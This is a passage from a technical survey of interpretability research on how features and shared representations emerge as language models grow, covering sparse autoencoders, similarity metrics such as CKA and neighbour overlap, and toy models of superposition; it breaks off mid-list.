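Even an autoencoder with enough units to represent every feature can fail to learn most of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 units each. When some features were far more common than others, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the TopK design recovered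 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Yet every design explained about 71% of the variance, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing nearly all the rare features.

The features a dictionary learns also depend on the random starting point of its training. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 units on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that those started from different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in GPT-2. Across 96 dictionaries of 16,384 units, an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The dictionaries in the two studies differed in size and were trained on different parts of the models, so the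 results don't show that larger models have less stable features.

Features that rarely reappeared in GPT-2 were less common and contributed less to reconstruction. Their descriptions were more often about word fragments than about phrases or meanings. As a group, however, they occupied much the same subspace in every run, so Gerasimov and colleagues think the autoencoders had mostly divided the same information in different ways. If a concept gets its own unit in half of all runs, and a researcher trains one dictionary on a small model and one on a large model, the concept has a one-in-four chance of appearing only in the large model's dictionary.

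### Splitting, absorption and manifolds

A larger dictionary adds rare concepts to the ones in a smaller dictionary, but it can also replace a general unit with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one unit for mathematics, and a larger one separate units for algebra, geometry and statistics. Someone searching the larger dictionary for a single mathematics unit would then find none, although the model hasn't changed.

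Feature absorption leaves the general unit in place but makes it miss some cases. Suppose a model represents "city" along direction c and adds direction p for Paris, so that its activation for Paris is c + p. A dictionary with separate units for c and p needs both to reconstruct that activation. A dictionary with one unit for c and another for c + p reconstructs it just as well with only one active unit, so the sparsity rule favours this second dictionary. But its "city" unit does not activate for Paris. A researcher who compares this unit with a list of cities will find unexplained gaps and may conclude that the model has no general concept of a city.

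Splitting and absorption may help explain why larger dictionaries sometimes perform worse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 units on Qwen3-1.7B. On the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionaries were less stable at preserving the model's performance with the same number of active units. He, Wang and colleagues suggested splitting and absorption as the cause but did not test this directly.

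Features that form a continuous curve or surface (a manifold) instead of a single direction pose another difficulty. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe these points, but adding units, each covering a shorter arc, kept lowering the loss until the autoencoders had dozens of them.

In their mathematical model, the loss on a feature with n units falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, which describes how quickly features become rare, the number of features in a dictionary of N units grows only as

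N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would cover only about 5.4 times as many features. Even one manifold can use up most of a dictionary. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million units covered 3 million features.

It is unclear whether this happens in real models. When the points in the artificial data varied in distance from the centre as well as direction, the autoencoders soon stopped benefiting from extra units, and Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real activations. If larger models represent common quantities as more detailed manifolds, a dictionary of fixed size could cover fewer other concepts as the model grows.

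### A reported threshold at 410 million parameters

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) claim to have found size thresholds for features in nine subject areas, from physics to philosophy. They ran 26,074 exam questions from MMLU and a harder version through ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token.

Their dictionary had 512 units, a tenth of the 12-billion-parameter model's width of 5,120, and only 211 of them were ever active during training. They also set k to 1, so each question activated exactly one unit. They chose these settings because this combination gave the highest average label scores.

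The researchers used a dictionary for the 12-billion-parameter model instead of training a new one for each model size. They rotated the activations of the nine smaller models to match that model's as closely as possible, then measured what percentage of the labelled units became active.

Activation appears to have a clear size threshold. Models with up to 160 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the labelled units, while the 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%. Activation jumped at this size for most subjects, but for business concepts it reached a stable 90% only above 1 billion parameters. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store these concepts.

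But the rotation alone could produce the threshold. A small model might represent all nine subjects in a different geometric arrangement, in which case its activations would not line up with the large model's units. An appendix to the paper compares each model's pattern of angles between questions with that of the 12-billion-parameter model. The correlation is 0.34 for the smallest model, rises sharply from 410 million parameters and exceeds 0.95 from 2.8 billion. The features appear at the same size at which this match improves.

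Allowing only one active unit makes a gradual change look more abrupt. Suppose unit A scores 5.0 on thousands of questions and unit B scores 4.9, so only A becomes active. If a slightly better rotation raises B's score to 5.1, B replaces A on all of those questions. A small improvement in the match could switch on many units in this way.

Results from training the 12-billion-parameter model also support this. Sawmya and colleagues applied the dictionary from the end of training to earlier checkpoints. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. The model is unlikely to have lost about a third of its concepts and then relearned them. A change in how it represented them would also reduce the match with the final dictionary, and Sawmya and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation.

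The labels are loose as well. A unit counted as interpretable if its label distinguished five activating questions from five non-activating ones with an F1 score above 0.9, which allows at most one false alarm. The researchers assigned units to subjects by using a separate model to measure how similar each label was to the subject's name. The history category had three units, labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". All three also count towards other subjects, and none is specifically about history.

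The study therefore shows that small Pythia models don't fit the largest model's dictionary, but it doesn't show that they lack features for these subjects. Researchers could test for a real threshold by training dictionaries of several sizes on each model's own activations and fitting a linear probe for the subject of each question.

### Interpretability scores on untrained models

Comparing average interpretability scores across model sizes doesn't require the same concept to appear in every dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what such scores measure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three other versions of these models: one with all weights randomized, one with everything randomized except the trained embeddings, and one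 with the original weights from before training. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

A language model described 100 units from each dictionary and then judged whether highlighted tokens in new texts matched the descriptions. The control scored near chance, but the random versions often scored close to the trained models, even though their layers had learned nothing about language.

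The scores also rose with model size in every version, including the random ones, except the control, so a rise in average interpretability is not evidence that larger models have learned clearer features. The dictionaries grew with the models because Heap and colleagues used 64 units for each dimension of the model. They suggest that units in larger dictionaries are more specific and so easier to recognize from a description. Random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap was narrower at 6.9 billion parameters, which is consistent with high scores becoming easier to reach as dictionaries grow.

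Random models can score well because a random embedding is still the same each time a word occurs, and random layers preserve much of this information, as they did for probes. An autoencoder can then find a unit that is active only for the token "file", which a language model can describe perfectly. Heap and colleagues found evidence of this by measuring how many tokens activated each unit. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly continued to respond to only one or a few.

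Responses to the experiment focused on this difference. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reported that interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the results but attributed them partly to the labelling method. This account is second-hand, but it fits the token measurements. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They also note an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues in which interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones.

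Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomize the dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting points. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also scored close to the fully trained ones on tests of whether single units matched known concepts and whether researchers could use those units to edit the model's output.

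*SAE-Audit* (2026) found a much larger difference when it compared units with expert annotations of clinical trials. A trained dictionary detected 58 attributes with an F1 score above 0.5, a random dictionary of the same size detected 19, and the individual coordinates of the activation detected 5. This random dictionary was completely untrained, whereas Korznikov and colleagues trained part of theirs, which may explain some of the disagreement. The choice of test probably matters too, because a unit matches an expert's annotation only if it responds to a concept defined in advance, whereas an automatic description can be fitted to whatever the unit responds to.

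Standard benchmarks don't settle the question. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, a widely used collection, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The other measures varied more between repeated evaluations of the same autoencoder than people had assumed. A study of model size would need to repeat its evaluations and include a randomly initialized model of each size, like the untrained baselines used for probes.

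### Single neurons

Before sparse autoencoders became common, many researchers looked for concepts in individual neurons. A neuron here is one of the values inside an MLP, after the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each value. Because the function acts on each value separately, a neuron is more likely to have its own meaning than a coordinate of the residual stream.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used k-sparse probes, linear probes limited to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the one neuron that best predicts a feature. With larger values of k, it can detect a feature spread over several neurons. The study covered more than 100 features, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech and facts about people.

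On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but individual features varied. Some gained a dedicated neuron as the models grew, others split into more specific features, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear trend.

A feature that gains a dedicated neuron in a larger model may already exist in a smaller one, stored across several neurons. For example, a small model might represent French text through five neurons that also respond to other things, while a larger model has one neuron for French alone. A probe that uses one neuron (k = 1) would then perform well only on the larger model, but a probe that uses five (k = 5) might perform well on both. Gurnee and colleagues found many such shared neurons in early layers, where combinations of them represented compound words like "social security". They interpret this as superposition.

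Splitting can make a feature seem weaker as models grow. Suppose a small model has a neuron that responds to all French words, and a larger model has separate neurons for French nouns, verbs and so on. If the noun neuron responds to 40% of French words and to nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.4, which gives an F1 score of 0.57. The larger model has a more detailed representation of French but a lower score for its best single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at precision and recall separately, because high precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something more specific than the label.

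Larger models also have more neurons to choose from. The smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 MLP neurons, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 524,000. A larger collection is more likely to contain one neuron that closely fits the researcher's definition of the feature, even on new texts. To find out whether a feature is new in a larger model or only more concentrated, researchers need to compare results for k = 1 with results for much larger k at every model size.

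## Whether larger models share the same representations

Sawmya and colleagues compared small Pythia models with the largest one. In part of their analysis, they checked only whether two models arranged the same exam questions in a similar pattern, ignoring individual features. Other researchers have used similar comparisons to study whether models become more alike as they grow.

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that neural networks converge on similar representations as they become larger and more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's view that the objects we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, images and text are projections of one underlying reality, and models move towards a common representation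 of it as they improve.

Huh and colleagues tested whether models share representations, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. If the two models share representations, then when the vision model represents two images as similar, the language model should represent their captions as similar too. Huh and colleagues reported that this agreement increases with the capability of the language model.

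### Global and local scores

Researchers compare how the 1,024 items relate to one another within each model. They can't compare the two models' activations directly, because the widths differ and the coordinates have no common meaning.

Global scores use all pairs of items. The best known is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a matrix with one row per item and one column per dimension of the first model, and let Y be the same for the second model, both with the column averages subtracted. Then

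CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

Local scores compare only nearest neighbours. For each item, researchers list the k closest items in each model, usually with k = 10, and calculate the share that appears in both lists. The average over all items is the neighbour overlap. It depends on which items are close but not on how close they are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huh and colleagues saw only a weak trend with CKA and proposed neighbour overlap instead.

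### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on CKA even if they have nothing in common. Suppose two models' activations are independent, with n items, widths d_x and d_y, and a variance of 1 in every dimension. The matrix C = XᵀY/(n − 1) contains the estimated covariance between each dimension of one model and each dimension of the other. The true covariances are all zero, but each estimate has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). There are d_x·d_y estimates, so

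E‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1)

This is the numerator of CKA, up to a constant that cancels. The denominator also grows with width, and for two models of equal width d, the chance score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.33 at a width of 512 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096.

Real activations have far fewer effective dimensions than the model's width, because most of their variance lies along a small number of directions. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) give the chance level for any data as √(P_x P_y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and P is a model's effective number of dimensions. P is the squared sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares. If both models have 50 effective dimensions, the chance level on the 1,024 images is only 0.05, whatever the models' width. Even so, when Gröger and colleagues compared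 vision models of the same family on these images, the chance level correlated at 0.88 with their combined width.

Width also inflates CKA between models whose representations are partly shared. For example, if half of the variance in each model comes from a common signal, the true CKA can be 0.25, but the measured value approaches 1 as width increases and the number of items stays fixed.

Neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, which is only about 0.01 when k is 10 and n is 1,024. This level doesn't depend on model width, and researchers can use the same k for every model.

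Depth adds a second bias. As in probing, researchers often search for the best layers, here by scoring every layer of one model against every layer of the other and reporting the maximum. For M layer pairs with chance scores around μ and a spread of σ, the expected maximum is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. The last term grows slowly. Going from two 2-layer models (M = 4) to two 128-layer models (M = 16,384) multiplies it by about 2.6. As with probes, the similarity of neighbouring layers reduces the effect.

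### Calibration by permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling the captions, which breaks the link between the two models' inputs but leaves each model's activations unchanged:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same new order for all layers of the language model.
3. Calculate all the layer scores again and keep the new maximum.
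4. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times.
5. Sort the shuffled maxima together with T, and find the value τ at the 95th percentile.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

A perfect score remains 1, and any score that chance could easily produce becomes 0. If a small model scores 0.50 with τ = 0.40 and a larger one scores 0.60 with τ = 0.55, the raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

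They applied this to 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 vision models from five families, for a total of 204 pairs. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability ranking.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
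| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removes most of the evidence that global similarity between vision and language models increases with capability, although a correlation of 0.45 remains. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the models do have some global similarity.

Gröger and colleagues then asked whether models that give items the same neighbours also place those neighbours at the same distances. They used CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each distance r with exp(−r²/2σ²), so that a small σ gives weight only to very close items. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were near 1 but calibrated scores were near 0, and the similarity between most pairs of models was indistinguishable from chance. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on local distances, and called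 this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because models with the same distances must also have the same neighbours.

The kernel test may have been too strict to detect agreement on distances. Koepke and colleagues report that a caption's nearest neighbour in OpenLLaMA has an average cosine similarity of 0.50. The original protocol uses vectors of length 1, so this similarity corresponds to a distance of about 1.0. With σ = 0.1, the kernel turns that distance into a value of roughly 10⁻²², so even nearest neighbours count as unrelated. Two models could agree well on distances of this size and still fail the test.

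### Shared structure and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global score that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

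After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance on this measure, and scores generally rose with model size. You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight if its distance differed between the two models. A parameter τ, unrelated to the calibration threshold, controls how sharply the weight falls. A 10% difference in distance leaves a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01.

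| Strictness | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Correlation with language-model size, neighbours | Correlation with language-model size, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.913 | 0.770 |
| τ = 1 | 86% | 83% | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| τ = 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 0.376 | 0.388 |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.269 | 0.353 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.293 | 0.128 |

A stricter rule necessarily lowers the scores, but it doesn't have to weaken their correlations with model size. These correlations do weaken, which suggests that larger models agree more on structure without agreeing much more on distances, both locally and globally. Noise probably explains some of the decline, though, because the score at the strictest setting depends on very few pairs of items.

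If You and colleagues are right, the important distinction is between structure and distance, not between local and global. Shi and colleagues replied in October that the spanning tree is less global than it seems. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links that two models shared, so the tree score mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish whether they match more often as models grow.

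They also questioned the calibration. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and τ follows the layer pair where it is highest, even if the best real score comes from a different pair. Suppose a larger model has better real alignment in its middle layers, but also one unrelated layer with many effective dimensions. That layer raises τ and can cancel the improvement. In four families of language models, calibration had very different effects on the correlation between CKA and model size:

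| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56B to 7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7B to 30B | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70M to 6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend holds in Pythia, the family with the best control over training data. It also had the same direction in all four families when Shi and colleagues calibrated the score at a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The evidence for and against it is limited, since it includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA.

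The two teams' results for unbiased CKA, a version whose chance level is already zero, are also hard to reconcile. Calibration removed its trend in Gröger and colleagues' experiments but changed it by at most 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' experiments. This may be because one team calculated correlations across all the language models and the other within model families.

The results also depend on how large activations are handled. The original protocol clips them before comparing models. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Outlier activations are a plausible cause, because a few very large coordinates can dominate the distances between items.

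### Neighbours in larger test sets

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the closest 1%, a rather coarse neighbourhood. If the set contains few cars, a photo of a car will have the other cars as neighbours in almost any reasonable model. Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at ten and enlarged the set to 15 million items. Overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With a million items, overlap also rose much less with language-model capability than in the original test. When they increased the number of neighbours to keep it at 1% of the set, overlap stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

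Shi and colleagues point out that part of the fall in overlap comes from a change of scale, because the tenth-nearest item is much closer in a larger set. But the fall also depends on the models. When Shi and colleagues increased a set from 256 to 16,384 images, overlap between vision and language models dropped by a factor of about 11. Overlap hardly changed for copies of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their random seed. Models can therefore agree at a fine scale, but vision and language models mostly do not.

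Researchers dispute whether agreement is still increasing in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off, while *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it keeps increasing if the captions are informative enough. In both studies, agreement between vision and language models remains far below agreement between models of the same type.

### Similarity scores and size thresholds

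These studies mostly report gradual trends. All 204 pairs agreed above chance, including those with the smallest language models, so the results show no minimum size for agreement. The closest result to a threshold comes from a video test by Gröger and colleagues, in which neighbour overlap rose clearly with language-model capability only for the two largest versions of a video model. They suggest that the smaller versions limit how much agreement is possible. Calibration can also create an apparent threshold, because it sets every score below τ to zero.

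A similarity score compares models with each other, not with a known concept, so it reveals little about when a particular feature appears. Suppose two models are identical except that one also has a direction for truth, which accounts for 1% of the variance in activations with 50 effective dimensions. Their CKA would still be above 0.99. Neighbour overlap could also miss the difference if the test items vary mainly in topic.

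Low similarity doesn't show that a feature is missing either. If a larger model stretches some directions and shrinks others, its CKA with the smaller model falls, although a linear probe could still recover every feature from both. The rotation that Sawmya and colleagues used has the same weakness, because a rotation preserves the distances between a model's representations and so can't undo the stretching.

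Researchers could make a similarity score more relevant to one feature by choosing items that differ mainly in that feature, such as true and false versions of the same statement. This would require labelled examples, and researchers could use those to test for the feature more directly by fitting a probe to each model.

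## Limited width: when a model has room for a feature

A residual stream with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features than that because their directions can overlap. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a feature could first appear when a model was wide enough to have one available. Because directions can overlap, whether a model has room for a feature depends on its width, how much the feature helps, and how often it occurs together with other features.

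### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a very small network that compresses n numbers into m and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = average of Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Each xᵢ is the value of one feature and is zero when the feature is absent. The matrix W turns the n values into a hidden vector h with m dimensions, which stands in for the residual stream. ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. The importance Iᵢ is the weight given to errors on feature i.

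Column i of W is the direction wᵢ that represents feature i. To read it back, the network takes the dot product of wᵢ with h. Any other feature j that is present adds wᵢ·wⱼ times its value to this reading, an error called interference. The bias b can push small errors below zero, where ReLU removes them.

A network can handle a feature in one of three ways. It can leave the feature out, so that wᵢ is zero or nearly zero. It can give the feature its own dimension, perpendicular to all other features. Or it can represent the feature in superposition, where wᵢ overlaps with other directions and causes some interference.

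Which of these outcomes occurs depends largely on sparsity, the probability S that a feature is absent from an input. Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and 5 dimensions. Feature i had importance 0.7ⁱ, so the first feature mattered about 900 times as much as the last. When all features were always present, the network behaved like one without ReLU, which can represent only as many features as it has dimensions. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them by letting them overlap. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

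### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is simple enough to work out by hand. It has two features, one dimension and no bias, so W is a pair of numbers. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the other. Feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance r.

Suppose the network stores only feature 1, with W = (1, 0). It rebuilds feature 1 exactly and always outputs zero for feature 2. The average square of a uniform number is 1/3, and feature 2 is present with probability 1 − S, so the loss is

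(1 − S) r / 3

Now suppose the network stores both features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right, because ReLU turns the negative reading for the absent feature into zero. If both are present, the output for the larger value is the difference between them and the output for the smaller is zero, so each output is wrong by the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6. Both features are present with probability (1 − S)², which gives a loss of

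(1 − S)² (1 + r) / 6

Storing both features is better when r is greater than (1 − S)/(1 + S). At S = 0.9 this boundary is 1/19, so the network stores feature 2 if it matters more than a nineteenth as much as feature 1.

The network could also drop feature 1 and give the whole dimension to feature 2, at a loss of (1 − S)/3. This is best when r is above (1 + S)/(1 − S). As its importance rises, feature 2 therefore goes through all three outcomes:

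| Sparsity S | Feature 2 ignored | Both features overlap | Feature 2 has the dimension to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r below 1 | never | r above 1 |
| 0.5 | r below 0.33 | r from 0.33 to 3 | r above 3 |
| 0.9 | r below 0.053 | r from 0.053 to 19 | r above 19 |
| 0.99 | r below 0.005 | r from 0.005 to 199 | r above 199 |

A real network isn't restricted to weights of 0, 1 and −1. If the weight of feature 1 stays at 1 but the weight of feature 2 can take any value between 0 and −1, the lower boundary at S = 0.9 moves from 0.053 to about 0.046. At that boundary, the weight of feature 2 jumps from 0 to about −0.63 instead of −1, so the feature still appears abruptly.

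As both features become rarer, the best loss falls continuously, but the weight of feature 2 switches abruptly from 0 to −1. With r = 0.1 and weights restricted to 0 and ±1, the best loss is 0.0067 at S = 0.80, 0.0061 at the boundary (S = 0.818) and 0.0047 at S = 0.84. The two arrangements have the same loss at the boundary, so only the slope of the best loss changes abruptly there. A probe for feature 2 would be at chance before the switch and above chance after it.

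With 10,000 features of similar importance, even the change of slope would be too small to see, because each feature contributes only about a ten-thousandth of the loss. The total loss would follow a smooth curve, as in the dictionary model of Michaud and colleagues. So a smooth loss curve is not evidence against abrupt changes in single features.

The calculation also covers features that tend to occur together. Let c be the share of inputs containing feature 2 that also contain feature 1. Overlapping the two features minimizes the loss when c is below 2r/(1 + r), which is 18% for r = 0.1. Above this limit, interference increases the loss more than storing feature 2 reduces it, so the network does not store feature 2.

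A second dimension removes the conflict because each feature can then have its own. More generally, extra dimensions make room for features that were not important enough to store before, or that clashed too often with others. Suppose, for simplicity, that each dimension holds two features in opposite directions, and that the network stores the most important features first. A network of width 512, like the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, then stores 1,024 features, and one of width 768, like the Pythia model with 160 million, stores 1,536. The 1,200th most important feature therefore appears only in the wider network. Real models can overlap directions much more densely than in pairs.

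### Partial and full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, varied the width of the toy model. They used 10,000 features, all equally important and equally frequent, with 50 present in an average input. In narrow networks, some features had vectors with lengths around 1 and the rest had vectors of almost no length, although nothing distinguished one feature from another. As the width grew, the share of represented features rose until all 10,000 had vectors of similar length.

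The transition is continuous for the group as a whole, because the share reaches 100% without a jump. Even below that point, the networks always stored more features than they had dimensions. Since the features are all alike, chance must partly determine which ones a narrow network leaves out, and two narrow networks with different random seeds could omit different ones.

The reason for the transition is a comparison of two costs. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width, while storing it costs interference, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. At some width storing becomes cheaper. Guo and colleagues estimate this critical width as

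m* ∼ E log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number present at once. The formula holds up to a constant factor of ordinary size. For their experiment, E log(n/E) is about 265. If some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and needs a greater width to fit them all.

Nobody knows the values of n and E in this formula for a language model. With a million features and 100 present at each token, the formula gives a width of about 920, which is between the widths of the 160- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models. With 1,000 present at each token, it gives about 6,900, which is more than the width of any Pythia model. So depending on the guess for E, the formula predicts either that the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters have room for every feature or that no Pythia model does.

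### Superposition and scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, for how loss falls as models grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to study where such laws come from. They gave features different frequencies and used weight decay to vary the amount of superposition at a fixed width. With strong weight decay, networks represented only the most frequent features. With weak weight decay, or a negative version that pushes each vector towards length 1, they represented nearly all the features.

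In networks with little superposition, the loss comes from the features they leave out. If the i-th most frequent feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, and the network keeps only the first m features, the loss falls as

m^−(α−1)

For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies in the data do.

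With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When ν unit vectors share m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of at least

κ = √[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

which is about 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. Squared error depends on the square of the overlap, so the loss falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. Liu and colleagues found this behaviour for a wide range of frequency distributions, although the loss fell even faster when frequencies were very uneven. At the same width, networks with more superposition also had lower loss.

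The two regimes lead to different expectations about probes. If narrow models leave features out, a probe for one of those features should stay at chance and then jump. If narrow models represent every feature with more interference, its score should rise gradually. To see how gradually, suppose that a feature has a value of 0 or 1, that 500 other features are present with values averaging 1, and that all directions overlap as little as possible. A probe reads the feature along its own direction and predicts "present" if the result is above one half. With the noise formula of Guo and colleagues, this gives:

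| Width | Standard deviation of the interference | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.14 | 67% |
| 1,024 | 0.81 | 73% |
| 2,048 | 0.57 | 81% |
| 4,096 | 0.40 | 89% |

Every model in this example has the feature, but a 75% cut-off would make it seem to appear between widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Li and Kim's grammaticality curves look more like this gradual change than a jump. This only weakly supports strong superposition, because an average over many kinds of error would also look gradual if the representation of each kind appeared abruptly at a different model size.

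Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models have strong superposition and that the models' losses agree quantitatively with the toy model. They also find that DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law agrees with it. If they are right, limited width should make small models noisier but rarely leave them without a feature altogether.

The match is limited as evidence, though, because Liu and colleagues are mainly describing overlap in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, where more than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. A model has to be able to output every token, so it can hardly leave one out, but nothing similar forces it to represent whether a statement is true. A model could therefore have strong superposition of tokens and still lack some concepts.

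The toy model also receives each feature as a number in its input and only has to preserve it. A language model computes many of its features over several layers, so a small model might have room for a feature but be unable to compute it. Liu and colleagues left out the transformer layers to study representation alone. In both sets of experiments, features also occur independently, which they don't in text, and the calculation above shows that co-occurrence can determine whether the network stores a feature.

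In the toy model, two networks with the same width and training data can represent different features solely because their weight decay differs. Ahmadian and colleagues showed that weight decay also affects how much performance 6-billion-parameter language models lose when quantized. If it affects superposition in language models too, a width threshold measured in one model family may not apply to another.

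Comparisons between public models rarely isolate width because developers usually increase depth too. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) therefore compares Pythia models only with others of the same depth. The 14, 31 and 70 million parameter models all have 6 layers, with widths of 128, 256 and 512. The 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter models have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. Even within these groups, the wider models have more parameters and lower perplexity, so the comparison rules out depth as an explanation but not overall capacity.

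### A reported split between widths of 1,024 and 2,048

Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, reported a width threshold in trained language models. Xu studied seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. The study tested whether the distances between activations in earlier layers reflect the information that the unembedding matrix uses to turn the final residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

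The score, called Subspace PGA, takes four steps:

1. Find the k directions in the residual stream that the unembedding matrix amplifies most (its leading singular directions). Together they form the readout subspace.
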